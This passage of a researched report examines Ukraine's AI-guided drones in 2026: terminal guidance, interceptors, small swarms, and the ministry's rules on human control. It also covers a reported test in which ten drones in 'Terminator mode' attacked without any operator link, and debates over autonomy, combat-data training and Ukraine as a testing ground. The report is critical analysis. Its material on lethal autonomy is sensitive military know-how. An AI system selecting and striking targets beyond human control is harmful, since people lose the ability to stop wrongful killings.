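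The announcement also doesn't mention jamming, decoys, camouflage or bad weather. The drones were multirotors of more than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms, so the result may not hold for smaller FPV drones with cheaper cameras. The organisers were hardly neutral, since Brave1's stated goal is to spread automatic guidance as widely as possible through the armed forces, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (9 September 2026).

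The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gave neither the number of strikes nor the number of failures. The increase is evidence of wider use, which the sceptics had found missing in 2025. It does not show whether accuracy improved, because launching ten times as many guided drones would produce the same increase with no change in the hit rate.

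Other signs of wider use are easier to check. Brave1 told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko in 2025 that more than 100 companies were involved in making drones with machine vision. By September 2026 the ministry counted more than 200 companies producing AI drones, a category that may not match Brave1's. By then, the state's online weapons marketplace offered 46 AI products.

Soldiers' accounts have changed too. In March 2026 members of the Khartiia brigade, where Raikov had said that only a person could pick out camouflaged equipment, described using Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The AI helps the drone recognise a particular target from a database, lock on to it and hit it, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("It is already impossible to stop the development"). Raikov could still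 be right, since a drone may recognise an exposed tank and miss one under a net, but the brigade now seems to find the technology worth using.

### What "95 percent automated" means

Drones that hunt other drones also use AI guidance. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that a company in the Brave1 cluster had automated 95 percent of the process of intercepting a Shahed, from launch to destruction. According to Ukrainian News' *Interceptor drones that autonomously shoot down Shahed scaled up in Ukraine*, an operator watches incoming aircraft in real time, selects one and orders the attack. The system then guides the interceptor towards the target, identifies it and locks on.

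The 95 percent figure is the share of the interception process that is automated, not the share of interceptions that succeed. It is unclear how the figure was calculated, and it could refer to the operator's time or to the number of steps. Fedorov said that the system had destroyed attack drones during combat tests in the Kharkiv region, but he did not say how many it had missed.

Hitting a Shahed in the air is easier in one respect than hitting a truck, because there are no trees or buildings in the open sky to hide it. Decoys remain a problem, however. Russia mixes Shaheds with Gerberas and other decoys, some without warheads, and an interceptor is used up even if it hits an unarmed one.

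### Do Ukrainian swarms exist?

An interceptor of this kind still needs an operator to decide on each target. Swarming could let each operator carry out more attacks, and Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, has gone furthest in using it. With its software, the operator sets the target and the drones coordinate which strikes first, adjusting if, for instance, one has a low battery. A Ukrainian officer said units had used the software more than 100 times to lay mines and to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure, according to dev.ua's *Ukraine is the first in the world to regularly use swarms*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. A mission usually involves one reconnaissance drone and two strike drones. Swarmer had also tested 25 drones together and planned a test with 100.

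The software cuts the crew for such a mission from nine people to three, which still leaves one person for every drone. To offset Russia's advantage in manpower as the software's supporters hope, the same crew would have to handle far more aircraft.

People disagreed in 2026 about whether these missions count as swarms. *Sci-fi or battlefield reality*, an AFP report in Malay Mail, describes a conference in Lviv where military expert Yury Fedorenko said that everyone he spoke to wanted to see the swarms and asked where they were. Alex Fink, Swarmer's American chief executive, told AFP that the company had been deploying early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. In some missions the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots take over for the attack. In others, operators choose the targets and the drones carry out the strikes.

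Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said the existing projects were small but growing and thought mass deployment possible in the coming years. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, called swarms "totally overhyped". His company sells autonomy for individual drones, so he has an interest in playing swarms down, as Fink has in promoting them.

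Much of the disagreement is about scale. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (August 2026) points out that 100 drones on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo rather than a swarm, because they do not reassign targets among themselves after losses. By that test, Russia's mass Shahed attacks are not swarms, while Swarmer's system shows some real swarm behaviour with three, eight or 25 drones. Militarnyi concludes that neither side has yet achieved such coordination with large numbers of drones. This reconciles most of the claims, since Ukraine has used small swarms in combat but the swarms of hundreds that people hoped to see in Lviv do not appear to exist.

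### Kostenko's forecast for 2026

Roman Kostenko, Fedienko's colleague on the defence committee, had expected faster progress. In December 2025 he told a youth security forum in Kyiv that swarms controlled by a single operator could appear in 2026. Hundreds of drones would patrol the "grey zones" between Ukrainian and Russian positions, detect targets and report movement, some flying while others recharged at base stations. Kostenko ruled out full autonomy and said a person would stay involved in decisions, according to dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*.

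By early December 2026 there was no public evidence of such a system. The closest official announcement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, is about cargo drones. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, though the ministry gives no starting figure.

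The ministry calls these drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, which is hard to accept because it also says secure communications keep them on course. It is also unclear whether the drones are a swarm, since the ministry describes software that plans routes for the group but doesn't mention the drones dividing up work among themselves.

Combat units have made similar progress. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. Another Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering, makes modules that come closer to Kostenko's patrols. They let a small reconnaissance drone fly to an observation point, watch for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The pilot only turns the camera, so one operator can run several drones.

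Going from several drones per operator to hundreds is difficult because an operator's attention is limited. If each bomber flies 25 minutes each way and needs five minutes of a pilot's time, one pilot could handle about eleven, provided they arrive at perfectly spaced intervals. With 200 patrol drones on 40-minute flights, an operator could give each one 12 seconds per flight. Software would have to process nearly all the video and select what was worth showing to a person.

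Kostenko was right that one operator would control more drones in 2026, but the public examples involve around five, not hundreds. On 10 November, LB.ua still described swarming as the next step for Ukraine's drones.

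## Who should decide to kill, and is Ukraine a testing ground for military AI?

Fedienko has made no known public statement on human control of lethal force, the law of autonomous weapons or Ukraine as a testing ground for military AI. Several better-known Ukrainians have spoken about these issues, including two ministers, the head of the president's office and the commander of the drone forces.

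### What do Ukraine's rules forbid?

Ukraine's defence ministry bans fully autonomous attacks, but journalists and analysts describe the ban in three different ways. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (UNITED24 Media, August 2026) reports that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, which would not cover empty vehicles or other drones. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits any use of AI in the final stage.

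Mako's version can't be right as it stands, because the ministry ran trials of terminal guidance in 2026. UNITED24 Media's version fits those trials better, but it is hard to apply to a jammed drone. In the earlier truck example, the pilot may see nothing for the last 43 seconds. If the "final stages" include those seconds, terminal guidance under jamming breaks the rule. If the pilot only has to verify the truck before handing over control, the rule allows it, which is presumably how the army reads it.

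UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. The ban may therefore be an internal rule that the ministry could change without public debate. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at a press event in June 2026 indicated that the government was already discussing looser rules with defence companies.

Ukraine has been more cautious about military AI abroad than at home. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it listed the risks it saw, including an arms race that produces fully autonomous weapons, a loss of human control through excessive reliance on AI, and civilian deaths from weapons that misidentify targets. A year earlier, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's white paper on AI regulation had left the defence sector unregulated, on the grounds that the state should not limit AI products that help to fight the enemy.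 A government can consistently want international limits that would also bind Russia while refusing to bind itself alone. But Mako lists Russia, the United States and China among the powers that resist binding rules, so Ukraine could wait a long time for such limits.

The armed forces also adopted a Concept for the Use of AI by March 2026. dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* credits it to the military, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data* to the defence ministry. Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, and Colonel Vitaliy Dobryansky, head of the forces' innovation department, announced the concept. They said the military had already formed units to test AI in combat and send feedback to improve it. Neither article mentions a rule on human control.

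Much more detailed guidance appears in Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), a booklet of recommendations for Ukraine's forces from a Swiss humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its main recommendations on autonomous drones are:

- A person should keep "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack.
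- Units should use the drones only where they know how many civilians are present and where a person can intervene.
- Units must keep them out of densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity, such as defence against an attack.
- A drone that loses its link should switch to a safe mode, by returning to base, shutting down or disabling itself.

The last of these would remove much of the military reason for full autonomy, because a jammer that sends every autonomous drone home protects the truck just as well as one that cuts off a pilot's video.

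This recommendation doesn't seem to cover terminal guidance, because Geneva Call defines an autonomous system as one that can detect, identify, select and attack targets by itself. But the booklet also tells the crews of all drones to follow the situation in real time during an attack, so that they can suspend it immediately if civilians are at risk. A crew whose link is jammed can't suspend the attack, even if a second drone outside the jammed area shows them a civilian beside the truck.

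### The case for drones that find and strike targets

Mykhailo Fedorov has argued for more autonomy for at least a year, and his timetable has shortened. In July 2025, as digital minister, he told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. In June 2026, as defence minister, he told the broadcaster TSN that autonomy was the next step, when "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*. After his dismissal that summer, he predicted that autonomous systems would attack targets and later fight one another, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. He said his removal might slow the overhaul of the military but would not stop it.

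According to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026), Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, similarly called for the "full integration of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" into warfare, including drones that identify targets and manoeuvre by themselves. He was speaking at the Kyiv Security Forum in April 2026.

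One of Fedorov's reasons is the safety of Ukrainian pilots. Russia has reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt them, and he wants to move them away from the front. He told RBC-Ukraine that his goal was for an operator to control a battlefield drone from any city in the country. Pilot safety is a good reason for flying drones remotely but a weaker one for letting a drone choose whom to kill, since a pilot in Lviv is out of Rubicon's reach and can still approve each target. The argument for full autonomy has to rest on cases where the link fails or where there are more drones than people to watch them.

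Another argument is that Russia will build such weapons anyway, and its V2U and Molniya drones are some evidence for this. Kramer (2026), in *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile of Fedorov, describes a worldwide race for them. But the deaths in Zaporizhzhia show what can go wrong, and that drone's error was not peculiar to Russian software. President Zelensky has called the spread of such weapons a danger. Khomenko (2025), in *Zelenskyy Warns World*, reports that he told the UN General Assembly that armed drones could soon attack pre-designated targets without human involvement, and that drones are harder to stop than conventional weapons.

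### Brovdi's warning and the value of a human veto

The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported on 28 September 2026 that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has warned that people could lose control of military AI. His warning deserves attention because few people would benefit more from better drones.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that a commander still exercises control before launch, by limiting the area and time of the attack. This is a reasonable answer for a single drone, because a small quadcopter's battery usually lasts less than an hour, which limits the harm it can do if it is faulty. The answer is weaker for a large fleet. Thousands of drones with the same software will make the same mistake in the same circumstances, such as taking a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and without communication links nobody can correct the drones already in the air.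 In its UN submission, Ukraine also warns that an enemy could tamper with the software so that the weapon can no longer select targets properly.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that human approval is worth much. He told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators almost always come under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. He also said that it changes nothing if a pilot disagrees with the AI and turns out to be right. That is hard to accept, because a pilot who correctly identifies a tractor and can stop the drone would save the farmer's life.

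A simple calculation shows when the pressure on operators matters. If software proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and the person reviewing them stops a share c of the wrong ones, then

wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 5 percent are wrong. With no reviewer, the drones make 50 wrongful strikes. A careful reviewer who stops 80 percent of the errors reduces that to 10, while a hurried one who stops only 10 percent leaves 45. Hoskins is right about the hurried reviewer, but this is a reason to give the reviewer more time or fewer drones. With either choice, some real targets will drive away while the reviewer is looking at the picture.

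Hoskins does not expect law or ethics to settle the matter in wartime. He said that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that international law will always clash with that to some extent.

### The "Terminator" test

Ukraine may already have tried drones that attack without human approval. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a test from two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and co-owner of Aero Center. He was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

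The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. They searched the area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

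This goes further than the highest level of autonomy described earlier, in which a person sets both an area and a type of target. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the area was the only limit. A drone can keep searching after the situation has changed, and may find a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. A defender of the test could say that this is nothing new, because artillery crews also fire at places where they cannot see each person, but a shell lands at roughly the chosen point within a minute or so of the decision to fire.

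Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence of the killings, according to UNITED24 Media, and Kyiv has not confirmed them. A manufacturer can benefit from a reputation for advanced technology, but his story was awkward for the government whose embassy was hosting him, which makes pure invention less likely. The claim that these were the first such killings is also uncertain. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, had been among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone autonomously.

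Tom's Hardware reports that one academic told New Scientist the attack must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective. The numbers are too small to support this. If each drone could destroy one target, two soldiers and a truck make three hits from ten launches, or 30 percent. That is higher than the rate frontline operators gave CSIS for most FPV missions and roughly matches the low end for highly skilled pilots. Kokhanovskyy did not say how many targets the drones missed. Ukraine did not scale up the technology, but either the ministry's ban or poor results could explain that. Another academic objected on principle, regardless of the hit rate, calling the attack a theft of human dignity.

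If Kokhanovskyy is right, official assurances of human control are weaker than they sound, even if nobody lied. Ukraine says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and one test of ten drones would not contradict that. Some months after mid-2024, Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to Ukraine's government, still said that "killer robots" were not yet in use on the battlefield, Nover reports in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. The ministry's present rules may also be newer than the test, which the public learned of only because a manufacturer talked about it.

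Outsiders would find it hard to check such an assurance because, as Mako points out, a drone without a link may leave no operator log or video. The pilots who inspected the site near Chasiv Yar could see a wrecked truck, but they could not tell whether a dead soldier had been wounded or surrendering when the drone arrived. Geneva Call recommends that crews record and keep the video, the drone's flight data and the commands they send, but they cannot do this if the drone transmits nothing and then blows itself up.

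Mako also asks who would be responsible for an unlawful killing: the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. The law already settles some of this. Under the rules that Geneva Call summarises, autonomy does not remove legal responsibility, the state answers for its forces, and a commander can face prosecution for approving an unlawful order or for failing to act on violations they knew or should have known about. Proof is the harder problem, because a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew before launch about the software's errors, and the best evidence of what the drone did would often be gone.

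Mako wrote in August 2026 that states had discussed autonomous weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional weapons without agreeing on binding rules. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that clarity was plainly needed.

### Training AI on combat data

In March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train AI on footage from the war. Fedorov, who announced it, said that "the future of warfare is autonomous systems", according to Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development*. The footage collection holds millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and the ministry keeps updating it.

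In an annotated image, somebody has marked the objects, for instance by drawing a box around a truck and labelling it. During training, a model predicts where the truck is, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model slightly to make its next prediction closer. A company could photograph trucks on a test range, but it would struggle to stage thousands of them under nets, in smoke, at night or half hidden by trees, as seen through a cheap, shaking camera. Constant updates matter because the Russians change their camouflage.

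Partners train their models on a platform at the ministry's defence innovation centre, without direct access to the sensitive databases. This should stop a foreign company from taking footage that reveals Ukrainian positions or tactics. The protection is probably imperfect, since researchers have sometimes recovered training data from finished models.

Partners gain models trained on a modern war, and Ukraine develops its own systems faster. Its DELTA battlefield system already uses neural networks trained on this data to detect targets on the ground and in the air. Fedorov presents the exchange as benefiting both sides, and it may well do so, but neither Militarnyi nor Euromaidan Press mentions what partners pay or whether they may sell the trained models elsewhere. If partners can sell them freely, Ukraine has less control over what it gets in return and no control over where software trained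 on its battles is used.

Fedorov said in March that the scheme was meant to help drones detect targets faster and support decisions on the battlefield, which sounds as if a person would still decide. But the same trained model can be used to mark a truck for a pilot's approval or to steer the drone into the truck without it. Engineers choose between the two when they write the software around the model, so restricting access to the data would not by itself keep a person in charge.

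### The Order of Malta's objection

The best-known objection to using Ukraine as an AI testing ground comes from the Order of Malta, a Catholic order that does humanitarian work and has its own diplomats. Makarevych (2026) reported the objection in the Kyiv Post on 3 July, in *Order of Malta Calls for Human-Centered AI to Support Ukraine's Recovery*, along with experts' argument that AI must not become a playground for unethical experiments.

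The warning came from a conference about humanitarian work, which the order's embassy organised in Kyiv on 2 July. Participants discussed AI in humanitarian missions, medical aid and rapid response to crises, according to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's *Kyiv Polytechnic rep participates in int'l conference on AI use* (2026). They also discussed using it to clear mines and assess damage. The warning does not show that the order opposes the combat-data scheme.

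Its concern raises a fair question about weapons. A patient in a war zone may have to accept an untested medical system because there is no other, and a civilian near the front has even less say over an untested drone. Ukraine would reply that these people are already in danger from Russian attacks and that waiting for perfect weapons would not make them safer. This argument is convincing for a system that Ukraine's army needs and tests for the country's defence, but less so for one that a foreign company mainly wants to sell elsewhere.

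Some Ukrainian officials welcome the idea of a testing ground, at least for civilian technology. Oksana Ferchuk, the digital minister, invited Europe to use Ukraine as an "AI sandbox" in a Euronews interview about digital government, cybersecurity and resilience, *We want Europe to use us as an AI sandbox* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield* similarly argues that Ukraine is a good place to try AI well beyond drones, because its government makes decisions quickly and it greatly needs public services.
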